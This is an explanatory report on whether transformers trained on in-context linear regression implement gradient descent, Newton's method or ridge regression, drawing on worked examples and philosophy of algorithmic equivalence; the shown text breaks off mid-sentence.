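# Do transformers run gradient descent, or only match its predictions?

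## In-context regression and the procedures a transformer is compared with

Transformers are the neural networks behind today's large language models. A trained transformer can adapt its predictions to examples in its input without changing its weights, an ability researchers call in-context learning. To study it under controlled conditions, they train small transformers on linear regression, the problem of fitting a straight line, or its counterpart in more dimensions, to a set of points. The trained networks give nearly the same answers as textbook methods, but researchers disagree about what this shows about how the networks work internally.

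Some researchers, including von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, hold that transformers trained on in-context regression run gradient descent, which starts from a guess and repeatedly changes it a little in the direction that most reduces the error. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, trained transformers on the same kind of problem and concluded that they run something closer to Newton's method, which needs exponentially fewer steps. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*, still calls it unclear whether training produces the gradient-descent implementations that theorists have built by hand.

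### The task

Take a hidden rule that multiplies the first coordinate of an input by 2 and subtracts the second. Its weight vector is w = (2, −1). A prompt for this rule might hold two examples and a query input:

| x | y |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 1 |
| (3, 2) | ? |

The right answer is 4. The prompt doesn't state the rule, and the next prompt comes from a different w, so a network that had memorized (2, −1) would get the next one wrong.

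Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, defined the version of the task that Fu and colleagues, among others, reused. Each input had 20 coordinates. For each prompt, they drew w and every input from a standard normal distribution, computed y = w·x without noise, and joined the pairs into a sequence. The network, which had 12 layers and 9.5 million weights, had to predict each y from the pairs before it. It was trained for 500,000 steps with 64 new prompts per step, and so on 32 million different values of w. On new prompts, its error was close to that of least squares, the best possible method here. Twenty examples are enough to determine w exactly, so least squares then has zero error. The network's error (squared error divided by 20) was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

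The network must work out its answer from the examples in the prompt, because looking up the nearest rule stored during training would be too inaccurate. Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best match among the 32 million training rules would leave an error of about 0.2. The network's error stayed about as low when they trained on only 10,000 distinct rules, although the best stored match would then leave an error of about 0.5.

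Two processes here could be called learning. The first is outer training, which nobody disputes adjusts the network's weights by gradient descent or a close variant. The second happens after training, when the weights are fixed. Given a prompt, the network makes one forward pass, a single run of fixed arithmetic from input to output, and any estimate of w has to form during that pass, in temporary values that differ from prompt to prompt. The claim that transformers learn in context "by gradient descent" is about the forward pass. It supposes that gradient descent updates an estimate of the 20 numbers in w while the network's 9.5 million weights stay fixed.

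### The parts of a transformer

A transformer receives its input as a sequence of vectors, one for each token. A token in language is a word or part of one, but in these experiments it is a piece of the regression data. Garg and colleagues give each x one token and each y another. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses a single token (x, y) for each pair, as von Oswald and colleagues do, and a query token (x, 0), with a zero in place of the unknown y. The second format is simpler for the network because, with separate tokens, it has to bring each x together with its y before it can multiply them.

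The vector at each position passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. If a network carries an estimate from step to step, the estimate has to be in the residual stream.

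Attention moves information between tokens. An attention layer contains one or more heads, and each head multiplies the vector at every token by three learned matrices to get a query vector q, a key k and a value v. (The query vector has nothing to do with the query input; the field uses one word for both.) At token j the head then forms a weighted sum of values,

output at j = Σᵢ aⱼᵢ vᵢ

and a further matrix maps the result back into the residual stream. In standard softmax attention the coefficients are, up to a scaling constant,

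aⱼᵢ = exp(qⱼ·kᵢ) / Σᵣ exp(qⱼ·kᵣ)

so they are positive and sum to one. Linear self-attention drops the exponential and the division and keeps aⱼᵢ = qⱼ·kᵢ. A linear layer therefore only multiplies and adds, and one can write out by hand what a stack of them computes. Most of the theorems concern this stripped-down version. Garg and colleagues and Fu and colleagues trained ordinary softmax networks, in which a causal mask also keeps each token from drawing on later ones.

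A full transformer also has a small feed-forward network after each attention layer, which transforms the vector at each token separately. It also has layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, mainly to keep the numbers at a manageable size. This division matters here because solving a regression problem exactly also requires division.

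### The candidate procedures

Let X be the matrix whose rows are the n example inputs, and let y be the vector of their outputs. Every procedure below uses two summaries of the data, the vector Xᵀy and the d × d matrix S = XᵀX, where d is the number of coordinates in each input. In the small prompt above, Xᵀy = (3, 1), and S has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1).

**Least squares** picks the weight vector with the smallest squared error on the examples:

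w = S⁺Xᵀy

Here S⁺ is the inverse of S if there is one and the pseudo-inverse if not. For the small prompt, the formula gives the vector (2, −1) and the prediction 4. When there are too few examples, many vectors fit them perfectly, and the pseudo-inverse gives the one with the smallest norm. With only the first example, that vector is (2, 0), and the prediction for the query is 6.

**Ridge regression** adds a penalty on the squared size of w, with a strength λ above zero:

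w = (S + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

With λ = 1, the small prompt gives (1, 0) and the prediction 3, which is a worse answer here because the data contain no noise. On noisy data the shrinkage helps, and there is a best amount of it. Zhao (2026) works through the standard case in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory. If the entries of w are normal with variance τ² and the noise is normal with variance σ², then ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ² gives the posterior mean, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error. Any network that trains well on such data should end up close to this answer, whatever procedure it uses.

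Both formulas define an answer but don't specify how to compute it. One method processes the examples one at a time and uses the Sherman–Morrison formula to update a stored inverse after each, so it carries a full d-by-d matrix from one step to the next.

**Gradient descent** from zero starts with w₀ = 0 and repeats

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − (η/n)(Swₖ − Xᵀy)

where η is the step size. With η = 1, the first four steps on the small prompt give the weight vectors (1.5, 0.5), (1.25, 0), (1.5, −0.125) and roughly (1.56, −0.31). The predictions for the query are 5.5, 3.75, 4.25 and 4.06. So after four steps the prediction is within two per cent of the truth, while the second weight, which should be −1, has covered less than a third of the distance. The query (3, 2) happens to hide the error. The query (0, 1) would expose it.

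Between steps, gradient descent stores only the weight vector wₖ, which is d numbers, and it uses the data again at each step. It can also run without storing w. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that one can leave the weight vector unchanged and update the targets instead, replacing each yᵢ with the residual yᵢ − wₖ·xᵢ. The arithmetic is the same, but the state is now one number per example, spread over the tokens. Failing to find a weight vector in a network therefore does not rule out gradient descent.

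**Preconditioned gradient descent** inserts a matrix that rescales the step direction by direction:

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − (1/n)Aₖ(Swₖ − Xᵀy)

Preconditioned gradient descent stores the same information between steps as plain gradient descent. In the version that Ahn and colleagues study, each layer has its own preconditioner Aₖ, which is part of the network's weights. Outer training can therefore fit Aₖ to the inputs that usually occur, but cannot adjust it to the current prompt. This is a serious restriction, because if Aₖ could equal nS⁻¹ for the current prompt, a single step would give the exact least-squares solution. Finding S⁻¹, however, is most of the work of solving the problem.

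**Iterative Newton's method** does that work. It applies Newton's method to the inversion of S, and improves an estimate M of the inverse:

M₀ = αS, Mₖ₊₁ = 2Mₖ − MₖSMₖ, wₖ = MₖXᵀy

The constant α has to be positive and below 2 divided by the square of the largest eigenvalue of S. The reason for the method's speed is visible in one line of algebra. If I − MₖS measures how far Mₖ is from being an inverse, then

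I − Mₖ₊₁S = (I − MₖS)²

and an error of 0.1 becomes 0.01, then 0.0001. Gradient descent only multiplies its error by a fixed factor at each step. On the small prompt, gradient descent with η = 1 needs 21 steps to bring the weight vector within one per cent of least squares, and iterative Newton with α = 0.25 needs 7. For an accuracy of one part in a hundred million the counts are 87 and 9. The gap widens when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. Fu and colleagues express this through the condition number of S, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest: the number of gradient steps grows in proportion to it, the number of Newton iterations only with its logarithm.

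Iterative Newton needs more memory than gradient descent because it carries a d-by-d matrix Mₖ from step to step. For 20 coordinates, that is 400 numbers, compared with 20 for gradient descent. A transformer could store this information across several tokens. In weights that Fu and colleagues designed by hand, the token for example i holds xᵢ and the product Mₖxᵢ, and no single token contains the matrix.

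Gradient descent from zero and iterative Newton both reach the least squares solution if run for enough steps. A transformer whose final answer agrees with least squares could therefore be using either method, or one that resembles neither.

### "Can express", "predicts like" and "runs"

The sentence "transformers do gradient descent" can stand for three claims, and they call for different evidence.

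That a transformer *can express* gradient descent means that some setting of its weights makes it carry out the procedure. For a single step this is not hard to see. Starting from zero, one gradient step predicts

(η/n) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x′)

for a query input x′. A linear attention head computes Σᵢ (q·kᵢ)vᵢ, and the two agree if the query vector is x′, the keys are the xᵢ and the values are the yᵢ times η/n. In the small prompt the sum is half of 2·3 + 1·5, which is 5.5, the first prediction in the series above.

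Transformers can also express many procedures other than gradient descent. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) showed that two layers of linear attention are enough for one Newton iteration of matrix inversion. Hagiwara wrote down weights for a two-layer network that fits a line to points in closed form, using layer normalization for the division. A proof that suitable weights exist for gradient descent therefore doesn't rule out these other procedures. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) makes the same point about language models, arguing that evidence that some weights would simulate gradient descent on a given task is not yet evidence that ordinary pretraining produces such weights.

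The claim that a trained network *predicts like* gradient descent is about outputs. Researchers can test it by running both on sampled prompts and measuring the difference between their predictions, much as Garg and colleagues did with least squares. Unlike a construction, this test concerns a network produced by training. But it covers only the kinds of prompt sampled, and it doesn't show how the network computes its predictions.

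To show that a trained network *runs* gradient descent requires more than showing that it matches gradient descent's predictions. The network's successive states must contain something that corresponds to w₁, w₂ and so on, or to the shrinking targets, and each state must follow from the previous one according to the formula. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) gives a strict version of this requirement for a linear attention layer applied repeatedly. The layer's weights implement gradient descent updates only if a single step size works for every dataset and at every step. Few trained networks could meet that standard exactly, so in practice the claim needs a stated tolerance and level of detail.

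Hagiwara's own experiment illustrates the difference between the last two claims. Hagiwara trained ten two-layer networks, each on different data and from a different start, to output the least squares prediction for a line through 50 noisy points. In the most accurate network, a combination of the terms in the least squares formula reproduced the output almost perfectly, with coefficients within 0.3 per cent of the correct ones, but any accurate solver would pass that test. To examine the network's internal computation, Hagiwara compared the number that layer normalization divides by with the variance of the example inputs, which the closed-form solution divides by. Their reciprocals had a correlation of 0.97, and Hagiwara concluded that the network uses the closed-form construction, allowing for the many different weights that give the same result.

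The conclusion is plausible for that one network, but the correlation exceeded 0.9 in only two of the ten. Another network had an average squared error of 0.00009, against 0.00006 for the best, and a correlation of 0.46. The measurement covers one token in one layer, so this network may well divide by the variance somewhere else or approximate the answer without explicitly dividing, and its predictions alone are not enough to tell which.

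## What it means for two procedures to be the same

Two networks can fit lines equally well and still differ internally, as Hagiwara's ten networks may. Whether they follow the same procedure depends on how much has to match. We may require only the same average outputs, or we may also require that every intermediate quantity and its effects be the same.

### Four grades of sameness

Two procedures meet the least demanding grade of sameness if their outputs are close on average over one distribution of inputs. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, used a measure of this kind to compare trained transformers with textbook methods. They drew a random set of examples and a random query, squared the difference between the two predictions, and averaged over many draws. This measure doesn't depend on how either prediction was computed, and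 it can be small even if the predictions occasionally differ a lot. For example, two procedures that agree perfectly except on one prompt in 100,000, where they differ by 10, have an average squared difference of only 0.001.

A stricter grade requires equal outputs on every input. The philosopher David Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, discusses an example that shows how much stricter this is. A computer returns 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the inputs 1 to 5, so it appears to return whatever it receives. For the input 6 it returns 126. Its rule is

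(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n

and the product is zero for each of the first five inputs. Unless the inputs are few enough to try them all, equality everywhere needs a proof, which is often feasible for weights designed by hand and seldom for trained ones. The term behavioral equivalence covers both grades: two procedures give the same, or nearly the same, outputs on a stated set or distribution of inputs. Without the statement of the inputs, the claim means very little.

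Two procedures can also share the same sequence of intermediate states. Suppose a second program computes the formula above but finishes by adding 2n and subtracting n, instead of just adding n. The two programs give the same output for every input. The philosopher Owen Flanagan, who gave this example, would accept either program as an explanation of what the computer does. Buller objects that the two explanations are incompatible hypotheses about which states the computer passes through. On his definition, each intermediate state of one procedure must have exactly one counterpart in the other. Whenever the first procedure goes from one state to the next, the second must go from the counterpart of the one to the counterpart of the other.

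Gradient descent on a weight vector and gradient descent on the residuals pass this test. Given the examples, each weight vector on the path from zero determines one set of residuals, and those residuals determine the weight vector, so the two procedures' states correspond one to one.

Iterative Newton is a subtler case. Suppose it starts from M₀ = αI instead of αS. Its error after k iterations is then

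I − MₖS = (I − αS)^(2^k)

while gradient descent with η/n = α leaves an error of (I − αS)^k after k steps. Newton's estimate of w after k iterations is therefore exactly the gradient-descent estimate after 2^k steps. On the small prompt from the previous section, with α = 0.5, Newton produces (1.5, 0.5), (1.25, 0) and roughly (1.56, −0.31), which are steps 1, 2 and 4 of the gradient-descent series. An observer who sees only the estimates, and who may skip gradient steps when lining them up, cannot tell the two methods apart. The differences lie in the number of steps and in the matrix Mₖ, which gradient descent never forms.

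The strictest grade adds causal relations. A film of a calculator shows the right digits in the right order, but painting over a digit in one frame changes nothing in the next. In gradient descent, each state produces the next, so resetting w₂ to zero in the small example would make the next estimate (1.5, 0.5) again instead of (1.5, −0.125). A network might hold a readable copy of w₂ in its residual stream that no later layer uses, and resetting that copy would have no effect. Two procedures are mechanistically equivalent if, at a stated level of detail, they also correspond in their intermediate quantities and in how each quantity causes the next.

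### Marr's levels and Pylyshyn's step counts

In *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr (1982) separated three levels at which one can explain a machine that processes information, using a supermarket cash register as the example. The computational level covers what the register computes and why. It adds, because buying nothing should cost nothing and the order of the goods should not affect the bill. The algorithmic level covers the representation and procedure it uses, such as Arabic numerals added from the right with carrying. The implementational level covers the physical device. A child with a pencil may use the same algorithm as the register on different hardware. Marr and Poggio had earlier counted four levels in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, with an extra one for committing an algorithm to particular mechanisms, so the number of levels is partly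 a choice.

For in-context regression, Marr's computational level explains why least squares is the right answer on noiseless data and ridge regression on noisy data. Gradient descent and iterative Newton belong to the algorithmic level, and so does the choice between storing a weight vector and storing residuals. Akyürek and colleagues assign their comparison of outputs to the computational level, but describe its aim as identifying the kind of algorithm the transformer uses. Matching outputs on ordinary prompts does not identify the algorithm, which belongs to the level below.

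Experimenters can still learn about an algorithm from its outputs if they choose the inputs well. Marr observed that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information they need. He and Poggio had proposed two algorithms, based on the same computational theory, for combining the images from the two eyes. Experiments on human perception persuaded them that the brain uses something roughly like the second algorithm and does not use the first.

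The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn called two programs weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs, and strongly equivalent only if they carry out the same algorithm. In *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of his book *Computation and Cognition* (1984), he argues that some behavior is evidence about the process behind an answer, in reply to the objection that psychologists observe only behavior and so can never establish more than weak equivalence. His main example is response time. A model that merely printed the correct response time next to each answer would explain nothing, because the time has to reflect the operations by which the model reaches the answer.

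Total time depends on the machine, so Pylyshyn compares how the number of steps varies with the input. A computer that can fetch an item by its name needs about the same number of steps however long the table is. A Turing machine has to move along a tape, so its number of steps grows with the square of the number of entries. Buller gives a human example, an experiment Saul Sternberg published in 1966. People saw between one and six digits, then said whether a given digit had been among them. They took longer for longer lists, but the digit's position made no difference. This suggests that they scanned the whole list even after finding the digit, which their answers alone could not have shown. Buller also uses the result to warn against preferring a theory because its procedure is efficient, and the warning applies to trained networks too.

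Pylyshyn considers matching step counts necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence. Buller is more skeptical, arguing that step counts can favor one theory over another only if each kind of computational state corresponds to a kind of brain state.

Step counts apply to transformers only indirectly, because a transformer uses the same number of layers on every prompt. The closest substitute is the accuracy reached after a given number of layers, and how it changes with the condition number. If accuracy improves across layers at the rate of Newton's method, the transformer is not taking one plain gradient step per layer, though it may not be running Newton's method either. A difficulty like Buller's also arises here, because converting layers into steps requires an assumption about how much a layer can do. Giannou and colleagues, for example, needed two layers of linear attention for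 one Newton iteration.

### No single relation of "same algorithm"

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no precise relation separates pairs of programs that express the same algorithm from pairs that merely compute the same function. The logician Richard Shore had asked for such a relation.

Their leading example is Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor. The modern version divides and keeps the remainder, while Euclid subtracted repeatedly. For 30 and 8, division gives remainders of 6, 2 and 0, so the answer is 2. Subtraction takes six operations to reach the same answer. A third version uses the distance to the nearest multiple. The multiple of 8 nearest to 30 is 32, which is 2 away, so this version never produces the 6. On some inputs it shares only its initial and final states with the division version. Mathematicians call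 all three the Euclidean algorithm, but the difference matters to someone who has to run the program on a processor that cannot divide.

Translating everything into one basic language doesn't help either. On a Turing machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, and the first two versions become the same program. Similarly, if we described transformers as individual multiplications and additions, every stack of linear attention layers would do the same kind of thing, and we could no longer distinguish running gradient descent from only matching its predictions.

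Whether two procedures count as the same also depends on the purpose of the comparison. Suppose a program feeds the output of one function into another. It can store the intermediate result, which takes memory, or recompute each character of it when needed, which takes time. Blass and colleagues expect a programmer with plenty of memory and time to call the difference an implementation detail, and a programmer with strict limits to call the two versions different algorithms.

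Even for one person with one purpose, two procedures may each be the same as a third without being the same as each other. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each stack by inserting papers one at a time, and merging the stacks. With one paper per stack this is mergesort, and with a single stack it is insertion sort, which textbooks treat as a different algorithm. Changing the stack size slightly hardly seems to change the method, but enough slight changes turn one algorithm into the other.

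Blass and colleagues give a strict relation that works, in which two programs must have the same states, the same initial states and the same rule for moving from one state to the next. They call this behavioral equivalence, though this report uses that term for matching outputs. They consider the relation too strict to capture what people mean by "the same algorithm", because it treats the versions of Euclid's algorithm as different. A later paper with the same title, *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), uses a metric to measure the distance between algorithms instead of classifying them as the same or different.

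The same problem arises in research on neural networks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a measure of whether two networks share an interpretation. Sun and Toneva avoid the word "algorithm" for what the networks share. They show that defining an algorithm without specifying a level of abstraction leads to pathological definitions of equivalence, and they define an interpretation relative to a chosen level.

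The claim "this transformer runs gradient descent" is incomplete unless it specifies which quantities in the transformer must match those in gradient descent. Two networks may agree in their estimate of w after every layer, while one stores the estimate in a single token and the other spreads residuals over all of them. They run the same procedure if we compare their estimates, but different procedures if we compare what each token holds. Neither comparison is more correct, but evidence that the estimates match is not evidence that the tokens hold the same quantities.

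### One gradient step from zero

A single gradient step shows how little a name can add. Starting from a weight vector w₀, one step of gradient descent changes the weights by

(η/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − w₀·xᵢ) xᵢ

where the bracket is the current error on example i. With w₀ = 0 the error is simply yᵢ, which gives the one-step prediction from the previous section:

(η/n) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x′)

No error term remains, and nothing in the formula marks it as descent on a loss. It has at least three other descriptions.

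The first gradient step is a correlation rule. Its vector, (η/n)Xᵀy, weights each coordinate by how strongly it correlates with the output. On the small prompt this vector is (1.5, 0.5), although the true weights are (2, −1). The second weight has the wrong sign because the only example with a nonzero second coordinate also has a nonzero first coordinate and a positive output, and the rule does not correct for this overlap between coordinates.

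The formula is also a kernel smoother, a method that predicts by weighting the known outputs according to how similar their inputs are to the query. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, with the inner product xᵢ·x′ as the measure of similarity. The label is slightly imprecise because kernel smoothers usually take an average. On the small prompt, where the outputs are 2 and 1, an average could not exceed 2, but the formula gives 5.5.

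The remaining description is a linear attention layer, whose weights von Oswald and colleagues construct explicitly. Here the algebra is only a regrouping:

(Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ)·x′ = Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x′)

*Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) calls the two sides dual forms and traces the connection to work by Aiserman and colleagues in 1964. Read literally, the left side builds a weight vector and can then discard the examples, while the right side keeps the examples and compares the query with each one. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) reports that recurrent networks, which read the pairs one at a time and keep a running summary, also learn this formula, and describes it as the same algorithm that a linear attention layer learns. The outputs are the same, but whether the procedures are the same depends on whether the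 stored quantities have to match.

The choice among these descriptions starts to matter at the second step. After one step on the small prompt, the weight vector (1.5, 0.5) predicts 1.5 and 2 for the two examples, so the errors are 0.5 and −1. A second step of gradient descent uses these errors to change the prediction for the query by half of 0.5·3 − 1·5, which is −1.75, so the prediction falls from 5.5 to 3.75. A correlation rule or a smoother applied once does not include this correction. Von Oswald and colleagues argue that the smoothing view is limited and comes from looking at only one layer, since deeper transformers can update the targets repeatedly. They are right about deeper networks, but their argument implies that a one-layer network cannot provide evidence for gradient descent over the other descriptions. In one layer, all four descriptions name the same computation and differ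 only in what they suggest would happen with more layers or another starting point.

More elaborate one-step results have the same ambiguity. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proves that attention with a kernel in place of the inner product can carry out one gradient step for a classification problem, again starting from zero weights. With zero weights, a classifier assigns every class the same probability, so the "error" on each example is its label minus a constant, which again doesn't depend on the other examples.

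### Whether preconditioned gradient descent still counts

A fixed preconditioner changes less than it seems to. If A is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, one can write it as BBᵀ, and a step preconditioned by A is then a plain gradient step on inputs multiplied by Bᵀ. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) uses exactly this change of coordinates. It rescales the inputs by C^(−1/2), where C is the covariance matrix of the input distribution, takes one plain step from zero, and arrives at

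η Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢᵀC⁻¹x′

which is a preconditioned step on the original inputs. Gradient descent depends on the units in which one measures the inputs, and a fixed preconditioner amounts to choosing different units. It seems reasonable to keep the name.

If the preconditioner could vary freely with the prompt, every procedure that updates a weight vector would count as preconditioned gradient descent until it reached a minimum, because for any nonzero gradient and any step, some matrix maps the gradient to the step. Requiring the matrix to have positive eigenvalues would exclude only steps that do not go downhill. Even with that requirement, moving directly to the exact least squares solution would count as a single step of preconditioned gradient descent.

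GD++ lies between these cases. It is von Oswald and colleagues' name for gradient descent that also transforms the input data at each step. The transformation rule is fixed but uses the inputs in the current prompt, so the preconditioner differs from prompt to prompt. One can call this gradient descent or a step towards Newton's method. The name "preconditioned gradient descent" leaves out the useful information, which is how the network obtains the preconditioner.

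### When any mapping is allowed

Matching the states of a physical system to those of an abstract procedure requires a mapping between them. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that, with a free choice of mapping, every ordinary physical system carries out every finite automaton, a machine that moves among a fixed set of states by fixed rules. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) reconstructs the argument. Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B, and we want to map a rock onto it from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, so we can label its conditions in the odd-numbered minutes A and those in the even-numbered minutes B. Under this mapping, the rock goes through ABABABA, just as the automaton does.

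John Searle gave the best-known version of this worry in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*. He said the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of its molecular movements had the same structure as the program.

Chalmers replies that Putnam matched only a single run. He requires that whenever an implementing system is in a state that maps to A, however it got there, it must go on to a state that maps to B, and the same must hold for transitions that never occurred in that run. Nothing guarantees this for the rock, since a slightly different morning would have left it in different conditions. But Chalmers found this requirement too weak on its own, because any system with a reliable clock and a dial that stays where it is set would still implement every automaton that takes no input. He therefore also requires that separate parts of the formal description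 map to separate physical parts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains.

The encyclopedia describes a further restriction, proposed by Anderson and Piccinini in 2024, that every physical state that maps to a given computational state should be equally informative about the course of the computation. A rock warming in the sun fails this test, because one can tell which occurrence of A it is in from its exact temperature but not from the label A. Not everyone accepts the appeal to what would have happened. Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count*, a rejoinder to Chalmers, defends a weaker form of Putnam's result without that appeal.

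A practical version of this problem arises with trained transformers. The tokens already contain every xᵢ and yᵢ in the prompt before the first layer runs, so a sufficiently flexible decoder, trained to read w₃ from those tokens, could succeed by running three steps of gradient descent itself. Researchers could then use it to "find" the states of gradient descent, or of Newton's method, in a network that had computed neither. A claim of mechanistic equivalence therefore needs a single mapping that holds for every prompt and is too simple to run the algorithm itself. Chalmers's conditionals must also hold, which researchers can check by changing an internal state and observing what follows, as formal tests of causal correspondence do. This check is easier on neural networks than on rocks or brains, because anyone with the weights can rerun the network from an altered state.

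Searle allows that causal restrictions can probably rule out the claim that a wall runs WordStar, but he holds that an observer still assigns computational states to a physical system rather than discovers them in it. Even if he is right, the question about transformers isn't arbitrary. Once someone has interpreted the numbers in a layer as a weight vector wₖ, it is a matter of fact whether the next layer's numbers follow from them by the gradient formula on prompts nobody has tried yet.

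## Evidence from matching predictions

Comparing predictions is the easiest way to study a trained network, because it requires no access to the weights and no theory of what the layers do. It tests only the weakest form of equivalence, whether the network and an algorithm give matching outputs, but much of the case that transformers run textbook algorithms began with such comparisons.

### The first comparisons

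Garg and colleagues compared their network with least squares and two cruder methods. One averages the outputs of the examples nearest to the query. The other estimates w by averaging the products yᵢxᵢ, which is exactly one gradient step from zero with η = 1. Both did far worse than the network. With n standard normal inputs in d dimensions, a single step with the best step size still leaves an average error of (d + 1)/(n + d + 1) on their scale. For 40 examples in 20 dimensions that is 0.34, and the network's error was 0.0006. The outputs alone are therefore enough to rule out that the network was taking a single plain gradient step.

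Garg and colleagues also held the examples fixed and differentiated the network's prediction with respect to the query. This gradient is the weight vector that the network in effect applies near that query. It pointed almost exactly along the projection of the true w onto the span of the example inputs, which is the direction of the minimum-norm least squares solution. They concluded that the network encodes some algorithm for learning linear functions, but did not say which.

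Akyürek and colleagues tried to identify which algorithm a transformer's predictions match. They trained transformers on noiseless problems with 8 coordinates and 40 examples per prompt, drawing weights and inputs from a standard normal distribution. After searching over sizes, they chose a network with 16 layers, four attention heads per layer and 512 numbers per token. They compared its predictions with those of nearest-neighbor averaging, one step of gradient descent on all the examples, one pass of gradient descent through the examples one at a time, ridge regression with several penalties, and least squares.

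They used two measures. Squared prediction difference is the average squared gap between two methods' predictions. Implicit linear weight difference is the squared distance between two weight vectors for the same set of examples: the one that best reproduces the network's predictions on many extra queries, and the one that the textbook method gives. The second measure can help when a wrong weight vector gives almost the right prediction, as happens after four gradient steps on the small prompt from earlier. There, the squared distance from least squares is only 0.004 for the prediction but 0.66 for the weight vector.

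Averaging over many queries would also expose this error. If both methods are linear in the query and the queries are standard normal, the two measures are equal on average, because the mean of (v·x′)² is the squared length of v. The second measure is less independent of the first than it seems. Its name can also mislead, because an experimenter fits the "implicit" weights to the network's outputs. Finding these weights does not mean that any layer contains them. Akyürek and colleagues used probes to search the layers in a separate test.

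Both measures of the difference between the 16-layer network and least squares, divided by d, were below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. The other methods matched the network considerably less well. Prompts with fewer than eight examples are the most informative, because reasonable methods give different predictions for the query. On these prompts too, the network matched the minimum-norm solution.

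Akyürek and colleagues then added noise of variance σ² to the outputs and varied the variance τ² of the true weights. The ridge penalty that best matched the network's predictions rose with the noise. In every setting it was λ = σ²/τ², the penalty with the lowest expected error.

Smaller networks behaved differently. On noiseless prompts with too few examples to determine w, one-layer networks came closest to a single gradient step, networks of two to four layers to ridge regression, and networks of eight or more layers to least squares. Akyürek and colleagues call these regimes algorithmic phases, but they note that a single gradient step does not approximate the one-layer networks well in absolute terms. It was only the closest of the methods compared, so the label overstates the match for those networks.

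A similar shift occurred when they varied the number of values that each token can hold. About 16 values were enough for ridge-like predictions in 8 dimensions, and 32 in 16 dimensions. Their hand-built transformer for ridge regression must fit a d-by-d matrix in one token, which takes 64 values in 8 dimensions and 256 in 16. The small networks had no room for that, so the comparison of outputs is evidence against this particular mechanism. A network could still use such a matrix by spreading it over several tokens.

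Akyürek and colleagues place these comparisons at Marr's computational level and leave open how the network arrives at its predictions. Some later summaries omit this caution. For example, the review *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) cites their work as showing that transformers can learn to implement the ridge estimator directly from examples.

### Why a well-trained network resembles ridge regression

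There is a simple reason to expect these matches. Let m be the average value of the query's output y, given everything in the prompt. For any predictor f, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

E(f − y)² = E(f − m)² + E(m − y)²

The cross term vanishes because y − m averages to zero for any fixed prompt. The second term on the right is the same for every predictor, so training can reduce only the first.

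With normal weights and normal noise, m is the ridge prediction with λ = σ²/τ². The first part is then the squared prediction difference between f and ridge regression, so this measure of agreement equals the training loss minus a constant. If a network matches the right ridge predictor to within 0.01 on this measure, its loss is within 0.01 of the minimum, and the match gives no further information about how the network reached that loss. As the noise goes to zero, m becomes the minimum-norm least squares prediction, so the same holds for the noiseless experiments.

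Akyürek and colleagues themselves make the core of this argument when they explain why the network prefers the minimum-norm solution. In *Transformers as Statisticians*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) state more generally that if the problems come from a known distribution, the lowest expected error under that distribution is a lower bound on the expected error of every in-context algorithm.

Bai and colleagues trained a single transformer on prompts with one of two noise levels, 0.1 or 0.5, which call for different ridge penalties. It came close to the best ridge predictor for each level and outperformed ridge regression with any fixed penalty. They describe this as algorithm selection, and they construct a transformer that does it by fitting ridge regression with several penalties to some of the examples and keeping the penalty that works best on the rest. But the result doesn't show that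 the trained transformer selects a penalty. The optimal prediction for this mixture is an average of the two ridge predictions, weighted by how probable each noise level is given the examples, and any network with a low enough loss has to approximate that average whether or not it selects anything.

### Different solvers, similar answers

Gradient descent and iterative Newton both converge to least squares, and both can match it closely after a few steps. Suppose there are enough noiseless examples to determine w, and each gradient step halves the remaining error in every direction. With standard normal weights and queries, the squared prediction difference from least squares, divided by d, is then 0.25ᵏ after k steps, or about 0.004 after four. Two Newton iterations from the earlier starting point αI give exactly the same value.

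When gradient descent stops early, its predictions resemble those of ridge regression. To see how closely, take an eigendirection of S, a direction in which multiplying by S only rescales a vector, by a factor s. Let η now stand for the step size with the factor 1/n included. Each gradient step multiplies the remaining distance to the least squares solution by 1 − ηs. After k steps from zero, gradient descent has therefore reached a fraction

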